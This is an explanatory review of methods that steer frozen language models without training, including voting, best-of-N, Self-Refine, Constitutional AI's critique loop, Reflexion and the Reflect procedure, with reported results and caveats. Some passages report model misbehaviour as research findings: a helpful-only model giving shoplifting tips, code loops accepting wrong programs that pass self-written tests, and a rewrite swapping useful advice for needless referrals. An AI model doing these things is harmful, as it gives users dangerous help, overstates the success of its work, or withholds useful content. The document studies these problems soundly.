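# Self-critique and argument as ways to steer a language model's output without training

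## Changing what a frozen language model says

A language model is a program that continues text, and its answer to a question is one of many possible continuations. Developers shape those answers mainly by training, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Self-critique and argument can change the answer without changing the weights. The model may write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it. It may question its own reasoning as a critic would, or set out reasons for and against a conclusion and weigh them. Several copies of the model may also debate each other. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, propose such procedures as methods in their own right. They also use them as low-effort baselines that a new method has to beat.

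A model is frozen when its weights do not change while the procedure runs. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish test-time learning, in which a deployed system alters its own state, from test-time scaling, in which it spends more computation on an answer. Critique and debate with a frozen model are forms of test-time scaling. Many frozen models had already been trained to reason at length before they answer, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call internal scaling in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*. Users therefore no longer have to prompt for some of the deliberation they once did.

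The most obvious reason to work on a frozen model is limited access. A company that builds on someone else's commercial model can often do little more than send it text and read the reply. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* that for many closed models, the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation) may be the only means of control. Training on human preferences also requires people to compare large numbers of answers, and a school or clinic is unlikely to have such comparisons for its own rules. Different uses also need different rules, and Bell and colleagues give the example of a tutor for young children and a medical assistant. A developer who has trained a model on one fixed list of principles may have to redo much of that training to switch to another list, whereas a developer who steers the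 model with text only has to edit the text.

Prompted critique and revision require extra computation on every reply. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Bell and colleagues found that a reply used an average of 961 tokens, including input, under a plain system prompt and 3,487 with prompted critique and revision.

### From probabilities to text

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is therefore a product:

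p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread, because the software divides every logit by it before computing the probabilities. With only three possible tokens, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to about 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and drops to about 0.51 at temperature 2. When the temperature is near zero, sampling is effectively the same as greedy decoding.

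The same model can give different answers to the same question, and every procedure that compares several answers relies on this. The most probable text is also not reliably the best. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes machine translation experiments in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string.

In the narrow sense, "decoding" is the step from next-token probabilities to text. In a wider sense, it is any procedure at inference time (when the model is in use, after training) that decides which text the user gets. Welleck and colleagues distinguish the two, using "meta-generation" for programs built on top of decoding that call the model as a black box, perhaps many times, and do something with the results. Other researchers use "decoding" for both. Critique and debate are decoding only in the wider sense.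 Their practical advantage is that they don't need token probabilities, which commercial interfaces were increasingly withholding in 2024, according to Welleck and colleagues.

Chain-of-thought prompting changes the text before the answer by getting the model to write out intermediate steps first. For example, if a car park holds three cars and two more arrive, the model writes that 3 + 2 = 5 before giving its answer. It then computes the probability of the answer "5" given both the question and the written steps. Worked examples in the prompt can elicit this behaviour, as can the instruction "Let's think step by step" on its own. Chain-of-thought prompting helps considerably with multi-step problems, but early results on value-laden questions were worse. *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) cites a 2023 evaluation by Shaikh and colleagues, which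 found that the instruction alone significantly raised the likelihood of harmful output on harmful questions and tests of stereotyping. The evaluation covered models from 2023 or earlier, but it shows that gains in arithmetic do not carry over to harm avoidance by default.

### Votes, scorers and judges

Majority vote means sampling several answers independently and returning the most frequent one. If five samples end in 18, 18, 26, 18 and 14, the procedure returns 18.

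A small calculation shows why voting can help. Suppose a question has only one possible wrong answer and each sample is correct with probability 0.7. Of three samples, all are correct with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is correct with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. With five samples, this rises to about 0.837. Voting increases the chance of choosing whichever answer is already more likely, so it hurts when that answer is wrong. If each sample is correct with probability 0.4, a vote of three is correct with probability only 0.352.

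If there is only one possible wrong answer, the correct answer needs more than half the probability to win a large vote. Models' mistakes are often spread over several wrong answers, and then the correct answer can win with less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right with probability 0.3. If seven different wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, a large enough vote returns the correct answer, but if one wrong answer has probability 0.4, a large vote returns that answer instead.

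These probabilities apply to a single question, and a benchmark average hides how they vary between questions. Voting does not help a model that scores 70 percent by always answering the same 70 percent of questions correctly and always giving the same wrong answer to each of the others. With unlimited samples, the vote's accuracy equals the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, which they are not if copies of a model read one another's answers before voting.

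Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the vote over chains of thought as a new "decoding strategy" in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5 percent with one greedy chain of thought and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 sampled chains. UL2, a much smaller model, went from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero both with one chain and with the vote, as one would expect when the correct answer never turns up.

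Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1, against 74.4 without weighting), because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions. That is a bad sign for any method that needs a model to recognise its own errors, although the test used token probabilities, not written critiques. Voting also requires answers that can match, as numbers can, and two replies to someone asking for advice on a divorce almost never will. They thought the method could extend to open-ended text if someone defined a good measure of agreement.

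Best-of-N samples N answers and returns the one that a scorer rates highest, so it works even when no two answers match. For example, a company could generate eight replies to an angry customer, score each for courtesy, and send the top one. The scorer may be a set of software tests, a model that predicts whether a solution is correct, or a reward model.

A reward model learns from feedback to score outputs by how much people, or another model, would prefer them. It should score a sincere apology higher than a curt one, for example. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning such a model from a user's feedback and then training an agent to earn its rewards. They assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. One exception they named was yes-or-no questions, where checking an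 answer can be as hard as finding it unless it comes with an explanation. Self-critique relies on much the same assumption, but the model does the evaluating instead of the user.

When the language model is frozen, the reward model can only select among its outputs, but selection can be surprisingly effective. Welleck and colleagues report a result from AlpacaFarm, a testbed for training on preferences, in which the best of 1,024 samples was competitive with a model trained on human feedback. However, the computation required grows quickly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far best-of-N moves the outputs from the model's ordinary ones, is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. This bound is 1.84 for 16 samples and 5.93 for 1,024, so 64 times the sampling raises it only about threefold. The reward model also only approximates what people want, so ranking more samples increases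 the chance of selecting an answer whose score is too high.

A judge model is a language model that grades outputs in an evaluation. Given two replies and the rule "be age-appropriate", it picks the one that follows the rule better. It may be the same kind of program as a reward model, but a reward model's score influences which text the system produces, while a judge model's verdict influences which method a paper reports as better. Using one model for both jobs would bias the results in the method's favor. Bell and colleagues had used GPT models to give feedback during training, so they chose a judge from another family, Claude Opus 4.8, and hired 162 people to check it. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators in 73.0 to 78.9 percent of cases, depending on the test set. It preferred the new method's outputs in 91.3 percent of comparisons, against 85.3 percent for the human majority.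 People therefore also favored the new method, though the judge's figure may slightly overstate its advantage.

### Where a procedure can act

A procedure can intervene before the model writes anything, through the prompt, as system prompts containing rules and chain-of-thought prompting do. It can also intervene in the choice of each token. Reward-augmented decoding, for instance, adds a reward model's score to the logits of the most likely tokens before sampling one, which requires access to those logits. Other procedures revise a finished draft, or choose among several drafts without changing them, as majority vote and best-of-N do.

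Critique and revision is applied to a finished draft. In Self-Refine, a 2023 procedure, one model writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it, with a different prompt for each step. Critical questioning tests the reasoning behind a draft against a prepared list of ways that arguments of a given kind tend to fail. For example, one question is whether a cited expert is an expert in the relevant subject. An argument graph usually helps choose among candidate answers. The model writes arguments for and against them, the program records which arguments attack or support which, and a rule computes which answer to keep. Debate combines revision with choice. Each copy of the model rewrites its draft after reading the others', and a vote or a judge commonly decides the final answer.

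Where a procedure intervenes affects what it can achieve. A vote can return only an answer that some sample already contains, whereas a revision can produce an answer that was in none of the drafts, though it can also replace a correct draft with a wrong one. Welleck and colleagues analyse revision as three components: something that writes the first draft, a source of information about the draft, and something that rewrites it. A compiler's error message gives the rewriting step new information, but it is much less clear that the same model's opinion of its own draft does.

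Debate also has an older meaning. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way for a human judge to supervise models during training. Two agents argue over a question, and the judge's verdict is the reward. After training, the agents can answer without a debate. When copies of a frozen model debate, however, the exchange itself has to produce a better answer, and no person needs to read it.

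### One paper's method, another paper's baseline

A baseline is an existing procedure that researchers run on the same questions as their new one to show how much the new one adds. A win rate of 80 percent means little unless the reader knows which baseline the new procedure was compared with. In work on written principles, the usual minimum baseline is the same model with the principles in its system prompt.

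New prompting methods quickly become baselines for later ones. Chain-of-thought prompting with greedy decoding was new in 2022, and Wang and colleagues used it that same year as the baseline for majority vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) then proposed debate and compared it with a single model's chain of thought and with a single model reflecting on its answer. Critique and revision has been both a proposed method and a baseline within one year. *Reflect* (2026) presents it as a method for making a model follow a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language. The paper contrasts its method with Self-Refine, which has no constitution, and with Constitutional AI, which uses critique to produce training data. Bell and colleagues use *Reflect*'s prompted procedure as the baseline for models they trained to do the same kind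 of reasoning.

A procedure may get less care when it is used as a baseline, because researchers have more reason to tune the prompts of a method they are proposing. They may also have to adapt the baseline. The original Reflect procedure rates a draft against each principle on a numerical scale, which lets the user set a threshold for revision. Bell and colleagues replaced the ratings with a single decision to keep or revise, and the frozen models then revised from 21 to 99 percent of drafts, depending on the model. When a model keeps four drafts in five, a comparison with the procedure provides little evidence about revision itself. Compute budgets can also be uneven. Three copies of a model that debate for two rounds after their first answers write nine answers in all, so a single chain of thought is a weak baseline for them. Matched compute would allow a majority vote over about nine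 samples.

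## Draft, critique and rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, gave critique and revision a simple form that needs no training.

### The Self-Refine loop

The procedure takes a model M, a request x and three prompts. The generation prompt asks for a first answer, the feedback prompt asks for criticism of an answer, and the refinement prompt asks for a better version. If yₜ is the draft after t rewrites and fₜ is the criticism of that draft, the steps are:

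1. Write a first draft: y₀ = M(generation prompt, x).
2. Criticise the current draft: fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ).
3. If the stopping rule applies, return yₜ.
4. Otherwise rewrite it: yₜ₊₁ = M(refinement prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ). Then go back to step 2.

Here M(…) is the text the model generates from the listed pieces, joined in order. Earlier rounds affect the model only through what the program pastes into the prompt. The prompt for criticism contains the request and the current draft but no earlier drafts, while the prompt for rewriting contains every draft and criticism so far. Madaan and colleagues include this history to keep the model from repeating old mistakes.

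Each prompt also contains a few worked examples. Those in the feedback prompt get the model to write criticism that identifies the faulty phrase or line and proposes a change. For a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, useful criticism identifies the loop as the reason the code is slow and recommends the formula N(N + 1)/2, while "Improve the efficiency" does neither. The researchers wrote many of the examples by hand for each task, along with lists of qualities to grade, so the model does not have to infer what makes a good acronym or a good reply.

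The rewriting can stop after a fixed number of rounds or in response to the criticism, such as a score or a remark that nothing needs fixing. Madaan and colleagues generally allowed at most four rounds.

In one example, a conversation about hobbies, someone mentions an interest in table tennis. The draft reply is that this sounds like fun and must be a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback step marks the draft out of three on ten qualities, with a reason for each mark. The draft gets full marks for relevance, consistency, safety and fluency, but only one each for being informative, interesting, helpful and specific, for a total of 20 out of 30. One of the reasons is that the reply contains no information about table tennis or how to play it. The rewritten reply asks whether the person has tried the game and suggests beginner tutorials on YouTube.

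A first draft followed by R rounds of criticism and rewriting takes 1 + 2R calls to the model, so three rounds take seven. If the program uses the criticism to decide when to stop, it can need one more call to criticise the last draft. The prompts also get longer, and the one for the third rewrite includes three drafts and three criticisms. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran the seven-call version of Self-Refine on small open models. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, a model with 7 billion weights generated an average of 1,374 tokens per question with Self-Refine, compared with 291 with a single chain of thought.

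### What Self-Refine achieved in 2023

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the time. They mainly compared its output with the same model's output without criticism or rewriting. Each cell below gives the score without the loop, then with it.

| Task | Measure (percent) | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Comparisons won | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
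| Replying in a dialogue | Comparisons won | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | Comparisons won | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code readable | Variables with fitting names | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Programs optimised | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
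| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues summarise the results as an average improvement of about 20 points, but the rows use different scales. In the first three, a judge model compared the two outputs directly, so a win for one is a loss for the other. GPT-4's 49-point gain on dialogue means that the judge chose the refined reply about three times in four, not that replies became 49 points better. Human raters who did not know which reply was which also preferred the refined ones, though less strongly. Over 100 dialogues, they chose GPT-4's refined reply 54 times and its direct reply 16 times, and called the rest equal. For GPT-3.5, the split was 36 to 23.

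The sentiment result calls for similar caution. Madaan and colleagues also ran a standard sentiment classifier on GPT-3.5's rewritten reviews. When the target was positive, the classifier rated every output positive, with or without the loop. When the target was negative, it rated 92 percent of outputs negative without the loop and 93.6 percent with it. So almost all the direct answers already had the requested sentiment. The judge model's instructions also favored more exciting language, and the refined reviews won largely because they were more emphatic.

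The gain on the concept-list task is easier to interpret. A first attempt at a sentence with up to 30 required concepts is likely to leave some out. The critic only has to compare the sentence with the list, which takes much less skill than writing the sentence. For the concepts animal, catch, horse, lasso and ride, one draft was about a cowboy catching a horse with a lasso, and the criticism was that "animal" and "ride" were missing.

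Rewriting barely improved the answers in mathematics, because the model seldom noticed its errors. In 94 percent of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When the program instead used the correct answers to send only wrong solutions back for rewriting, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1 to 68.9 percent and GPT-4 from 92.9 to 93.8. The paper's appendix on mathematics describes correct answers as steering the loop in general, not just in this version, so it is not entirely clear how much outside help went into even the near-zero gains in the main results.

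Mirzaei suggests a reason for the difference between the two kinds of task. Prose can be better or worse in many small ways, so a critic can find many things to improve. A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, so any change to a right one makes it wrong.

A loop that writes several drafts may also do better because it gets more attempts. Madaan and colleagues tested this by comparing one refined output with four ordinary samples from ChatGPT, and human raters still preferred the refined output to all four. The test was demanding in that the refined output had to beat every sample, but four rounds of refinement take nine calls, while four samples take only four. On mathematics, where samples can be put to a vote because their answers can match, Mirzaei found that neither Self-Refine nor Reflexion reliably beat repeated sampling when the methods used the same number of tokens.

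The loop also depends on a model that can follow the prompts. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote reasonable first drafts but often failed to produce criticism in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied good criticism, the model tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation. When ChatGPT criticised and rewrote Vicuna's mathematics solutions instead, the score rose from 24.2 to 40.5 percent. ChatGPT scored 74.8 percent on its own, so anyone with access to it would have got better results by asking it directly.

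### Critique as a source of training data

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had already used critique and revision to make a model less harmful. They trained another model on the answers this process produced, so that users would not have to wait for a critique with every reply.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model recommended busy hours and small items. A program then asked the model to critique its answer by identifying what was harmful, and next to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The program replaced the original answer with the revision and repeated these steps, so the next round started with only the request and the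 latest revision.

The wording of the critique and rewrite requests came from a constitution of 16 principles. Many were about harm in general, while others covered particular kinds of harm. The program picked a principle at random for each round, and every answer went through four rounds regardless of what the critiques contained.

In the grocery example, the first revision already advised against theft and suggested food banks. In its second critique the model called this answer perfect, but the program asked for a revision anyway and got nearly the same text back. In its third critique the model said the answer should point out that theft is illegal and discourage it more strongly. The answer already mentioned the law, and the model added a plea not to commit a crime and a statement that theft harms both others and the thief. In its fourth critique the model objected that talk of illegality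 might be too intense for young children, and it removed the mention of the law. Because the principles are drawn at random, successive rounds can call for opposite changes.

The model sometimes wrote a revision when it was supposed to write a critique, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues fixed this by putting several examples of critiques and revisions in the prompt, all in the same format.

The researchers generated four revisions for each of 182,831 requests, or about 731,000 in all. They fine-tuned a model on revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The resulting model answered in a single call. A second stage of training then used a model's judgements about which of two answers better followed a principle. Crowdworkers rated the model from the first stage less harmful than the helpful-only model, but also less helpful. These ratings are evidence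 about training on revisions, not about how well the critique-and-revision loop would work on live requests to a frozen model.

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models trained on human comparisons. Each successive revision was rated less harmful, but also less helpful. They warn that these scores become less reliable at the high end. When they read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later ones was harder to see.

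Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking the model to revise its answer directly. With small models, revisions that followed a critique scored as less harmful than direct revisions. With large models, up to 52 billion weights, the two scored about the same, though Bai and colleagues describe this result in one place as no noticeable difference and in another as a slight advantage for critiques. Skipping the critique would reduce the number of model calls for four rounds from nine to five.

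The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers, probably because the revision request already specified what to remove. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if an answer improves after a mistaken critique, the critique doesn't reliably explain why the answer changed.

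### Trying again with a written lesson

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, designed a loop for agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. A failed sequence of actions is hard to edit like a paragraph, so the agent usually starts again with a note about what went wrong. The cycle has four steps:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the loop ends.
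3. If it failed, the model reads the attempt, the verdict and its earlier notes, and writes a short lesson.
4. The program stores the lesson in a memory, adds the memory to the prompt and starts a new attempt.

In one text-based household game, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2, where the command to use the lamp had no effect. It concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, since the agent still picked up the mug first.

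The model judged its own attempts in only some of the original Reflexion experiments, though descriptions of the method often suggest it always did. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the program compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it had failed. With the relevant passages supplied, GPT-4's score on 100 questions rose from 68 to 80 percent, but a user with a new question would have no correct answer to check against. In the household game, Shinn and colleagues tried both a model's verdict and a hand-written rule that ended an attempt after 30 actions or when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same result. With the rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials.

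For programming, the model wrote up to six tests, and its code was run against them. GPT-4's score rose from 80 to 91 percent on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. On MBPP, another Python set, it fell from 80.1 to 77.1 percent because the loop returned the first program that passed the model's own tests, even if that program was wrong. Of the MBPP programs that passed those tests, 16.3 percent were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

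When Reflexion relies on the model to judge its own answers, the number of calls depends on how often the model judges itself wrong. Mirzaei tested this setup on mathematics, with up to three retries and no access to correct answers. Each retry takes three calls, to judge the answer, write a lesson and try again, so a question can use up to ten calls including the first attempt. A model with 1.5 billion weights judged all 150 of its GSM8K answers correct, although 39 were wrong. It also judged all its answers correct on 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Because it never retried, its Reflexion results on both tests measured a single chain of thought followed by a self-assessment.

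A model with 3 billion weights stopped after its first attempt on 77 percent of the GSM8K questions but on only 31 percent of the competition problems. On those problems it generated 2,592 tokens per question, while the smaller model generated 608 with the same procedure. A table of accuracies would not show this difference, so Mirzaei recommends that researchers report how often such a loop retries. The rates may also depend on how the model is asked whether its answer is correct, and a more sceptical prompt might have produced more retries.

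### Parts that researchers have changed or removed

Madaan and colleagues compared specific critiques, generic critiques and no critique, while keeping the repeated rewriting. Scores on code optimisation differed little, at 27.5 percent with specific critiques, 26.0 with generic ones and 24.8 with none. On sentiment reversal the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and zero. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, large models revised about as well without a critique, but the revision requests stated what kind of content to remove, so the models still had a direction. The benefit of a critique probably depends on how much the rewriting prompt already specifies.

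Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases where Self-Refine failed to improve code or mathematics, and traced most of the failures to the critique rather than the rewrite. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 percent. In the other 6 percent, the critique was good but the model carried it out badly.

Each extra round usually helps less than the one before. Averaged over the three models, code optimisation went from 22.0 percent before any rewriting to 27.0 after one round, 27.9 after two and 28.8 after three. The concept-list task improved for longer, from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7, presumably because a rewrite can add some missing concepts and still leave others out. Acronyms could get worse from one round to the next. The model scored its own acronyms in one sequence of four at 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, so the program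 returned the highest-scoring version instead of the last. It did the same for dialogue replies but excluded the first draft, so it could not return that draft even when it was the best.

Without a stopping rule, the model has to keep changing answers that may already be right. Shinn and colleagues tested this on 50 hard Rust programming problems by taking away the tests but keeping the written lessons. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 52 percent, from 60 percent with a single attempt. It stayed at 60 percent with the tests but no written lessons, and rose to 68 percent with both. On 50 problems, each eight-point difference is only four solutions.

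The loops also differ in how much history they keep. Self-Refine keeps every draft and criticism, while Constitutional AI keeps only the latest revision. Reflexion keeps one to three lessons, because the models of 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once. Developers still set such limits. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes a Reflexion agent that stores at most three lessons and discards the oldest first. Shinn and colleagues also found that, on HotPotQA questions with the passages supplied, showing the model the written lesson along with its previous attempt improved accuracy by 8 percentage points over showing it the attempt alone.

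## Critique against written principles

Constitutional AI drew its principles at random, so a reply could go through every round of critique without the model checking it against the principle it broke. This hardly matters when collecting training data in bulk, but a company that wants every live reply to follow all of its rules needs to check each one against the whole list. The Reflect procedure is built around such a check.

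### How Reflect works

The procedure takes a user's message x, a constitution C with n principles, and a threshold τ, which *Reflect* sets at 3. One frozen model M does all the work:

1. Write a reply with the constitution in the prompt: y = M(answer prompt, C, x).
2. Rate the reply from 1 to 5 on each principle: (s₁, …, sₙ) = M(rating prompt, C, x, y).
3. If the lowest rating is at least τ, return y.
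4. Otherwise criticise and rewrite the reply in a single call, and return the new version: y′ = M(revision prompt, C, x, y, s₁, …, sₙ).

A single rating of 1 or 2 triggers a rewrite, however high the other ratings are. In one example with four principles, someone asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The first reply mentions licensed dealers, sporting goods stores and gun shows, and advises checking local law. The model rates it 2 for considering all cultural perspectives, 4 for staying within the limits of an AI assistant, 3 for asking clarifying questions and 4 for brevity. In its critique, the model says the reply ignores how much attitudes to guns differ. The rewrite is longer, with an added paragraph about those differences, but it still doesn't ask where the person lives, because a 3 was good enough to pass.

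Under the revision prompt, the model writes its reasoning first, then a critique, then the new reply, so that the critique can influence the rewrite. The prompt includes one worked example and stays the same for every constitution. Each reply takes two calls, plus a third if it fails. The program could repeat the rating and rewriting, but the experiments used a single round.

The rating step saves money and avoids needless changes by leaving good drafts alone. It relies on a claim that *Reflect* presents as its main insight, that models are better at spotting violations in a finished reply than at avoiding them while they write. This is plausible for a principle such as "include a historical parallel", where the model only has to check whether the reply contains one. Self-Refine's good results on the concept-list task came from a similarly easy check.

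### What counted as a violation

The researchers tested GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and the small open model Mistral-7B on 500 single messages from the SafeRLHF dataset and 500 conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset. Both datasets contain attempts to provoke harmful replies. The full-sized GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 5 on every principle, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as a violation. The table gives the violation rate in percent, averaged over the principles, first with the constitution in the prompt and then with Reflect.

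| Model | SafeRLHF, 12 principles | HH-RLHF, 10 principles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7 → 3.5 | 10.4 → 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 → 13.3 | 16.9 → 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0 → 2.9 | 13.8 → 7.7 |

Claude Haiku 3.5, which had the most room to improve, broke an average of 5.7 of the 12 principles in its first replies on SafeRLHF and 1.6 in its final replies. GPT-4.1-Mini went from 0.9 broken principles to 0.4. Its average score on the five-point scale rose by only about 0.1, because most of its replies already conformed and Reflect mainly changed the ones that didn't.

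*Reflect* presents its lower violation rates as a gain in safety, since even rare violations can be serious. But the researchers chose principles that no developer was likely to have trained a model to follow. Those in the SafeRLHF constitution include using gentle humour, a poetic framing and a postcolonial critique, and considering the consequences of any advice for seven generations. Those in the HH-RLHF constitution include mentioning major events in U.S. history. When someone asked GPT-4.1-Mini how to cause psychological harm through online trolling, its first reply already declined and encouraged empathy. The model gave that reply 1 for humour and 2 for stating degrees of confidence, then added a joke about a dinner guest who juggles knives, which made the reply no safer. Unusual principles are a sensible way to separate the procedure's effect from that of earlier training, but with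 them the violation rates measure instruction-following much more than harm avoidance.

The researchers also had 50 people rate replies to check the judge. The judge agreed with people about whether a reply violated a principle 81 percent of the time for the SafeRLHF constitution and 89 percent for the other. People agreed with one another 80 and 85 percent of the time, so the judge is about as reliable as another person. But a disagreement rate of 11 to 19 percent is large compared with some of the gains, such as Mistral's drop from 4.0 to 2.9, and even a slight bias in the judge could matter. The researchers suspect that the judge, GPT-4.1, favours replies that mention each principle explicitly, which a rewrite responding to a low rating is likely to do.

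Conforming to the principles can also make the answer worse. When a student asked about taking notes in lectures, Claude Haiku 3.5 described four techniques and gave practical instructions for each. It then gave itself a 2 for prioritising local resources. The rewrite kept the names of the techniques but replaced most of the instructions with suggestions to visit the campus learning centre, the tutoring centre or the library. It also dropped the draft's only historical remark, although the constitution calls for history. The judge scored conformity to the principles, not whether people would prefer the new reply, so the scores could miss much of this loss.

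On questions with checkable answers, GPT-4.1-Mini did about as well with Reflect as without any principles. It solved 95.1 percent of GSM8K's problems with Reflect and 94.7 percent without principles. On a 500-question sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, its accuracy fell from 87.6 to 85.8 percent with Reflect. It got the same score with the constitution in the prompt and no revision, so the critique and rewriting don't seem to have caused the drop.

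Smaller models gained more from revision. GPT-4.1-Nano, the smallest of its family, went from an average score of 4.10 to 4.61 on the SafeRLHF constitution, slightly above the 4.55 that GPT-4.1-Mini reached without revision. The full GPT-4.1 went from 4.85 to 4.93, although in this case it was grading its own output.

The researchers also tried to use the method to make the model harmful, by asking for honesty, helpfulness and harmfulness. The judge still gave the replies 4.68 out of 5 for harmlessness, compared with 4.95 under the ordinary version. The tone became more combative, but the model did not comply with the truly harmful requests. Written principles apparently add habits to a model more easily than they remove restraint its developer trained into it.

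### When more revision costs more than it gains

*Reflect* also compares the procedure with an adapted version of Self-Refine. The original Self-Refine's feedback tended to drift from the constitution towards general helpfulness and harmlessness, so the researchers wrote the principles into its prompts and examples. The adapted version makes a separate critique, scores the reply under strict criteria and can repeat the cycle. The researchers tested each procedure on GPT-4.1-Mini with the 12 unusual principles and with a constitution the model already followed, which asks only for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

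| Procedure | Tokens, unusual principles | Violations (percent) | Tokens, familiar principles | Violations (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the prompt | 742 | 7.7 | 159 | 0.27 |
| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5 | 591 | 0.20 |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 1.8 | 4,502 | 0.60 |
| Adapted Self-Refine, all cycles | 20,744 | 1.4 | 9,267 | 0.53 |

*Reflect* calls the violation rates of the two procedures comparable, which understates Self-Refine's advantage on the unusual principles. One cycle of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect but used about twice as many tokens, which might well be worthwhile for someone who needs close conformity. The remaining cycles are harder to justify, because they nearly tripled the token use and lowered the violation rate by less than half a percentage point.

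With the familiar principles, Self-Refine more than doubled the violation rate. This would fit the idea that rewriting does more harm than good when most drafts are already fine, but the evidence is thin. The percentages match 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations out of 1,500 ratings, the number that 500 prompts and three principles would produce. A difference of five ratings could easily be chance. The evidence of waste is much stronger, because Self-Refine used 28 to 58 times as many tokens as the plain prompt on replies that needed almost no correction.

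Reflect can also make needless revisions. Its self-ratings tend to flag violations where the judge finds none, and the researchers acknowledge that a rewrite can introduce a new violation.

The main baseline throughout is the usual prompt containing the constitution. With the unusual principles, Reflect used enough tokens to generate five baseline replies, or somewhat fewer if the model also had to rate them. A fairer comparison would be best-of-N with the same number of tokens, using Reflect's own rating prompt as the scorer. *Reflect* reports no such comparison, so its results don't show how much of the benefit comes from critique and how much from further attempts.

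### Penal law as a constitution

A constitution written by a private company may contain principles that few other people would endorse. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) uses the French penal code instead. The procedure first sorts the user's message into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of a vulnerable person. The model under test writes a reply without guidance. It then reads the articles that the researchers selected for the theme, explains step by step whether its reply could lead to a breach of any of them, and rewrites the reply. The article on confidential information, for example, sets a penalty of a year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros for anyone who reveals a secret entrusted to them through their work.

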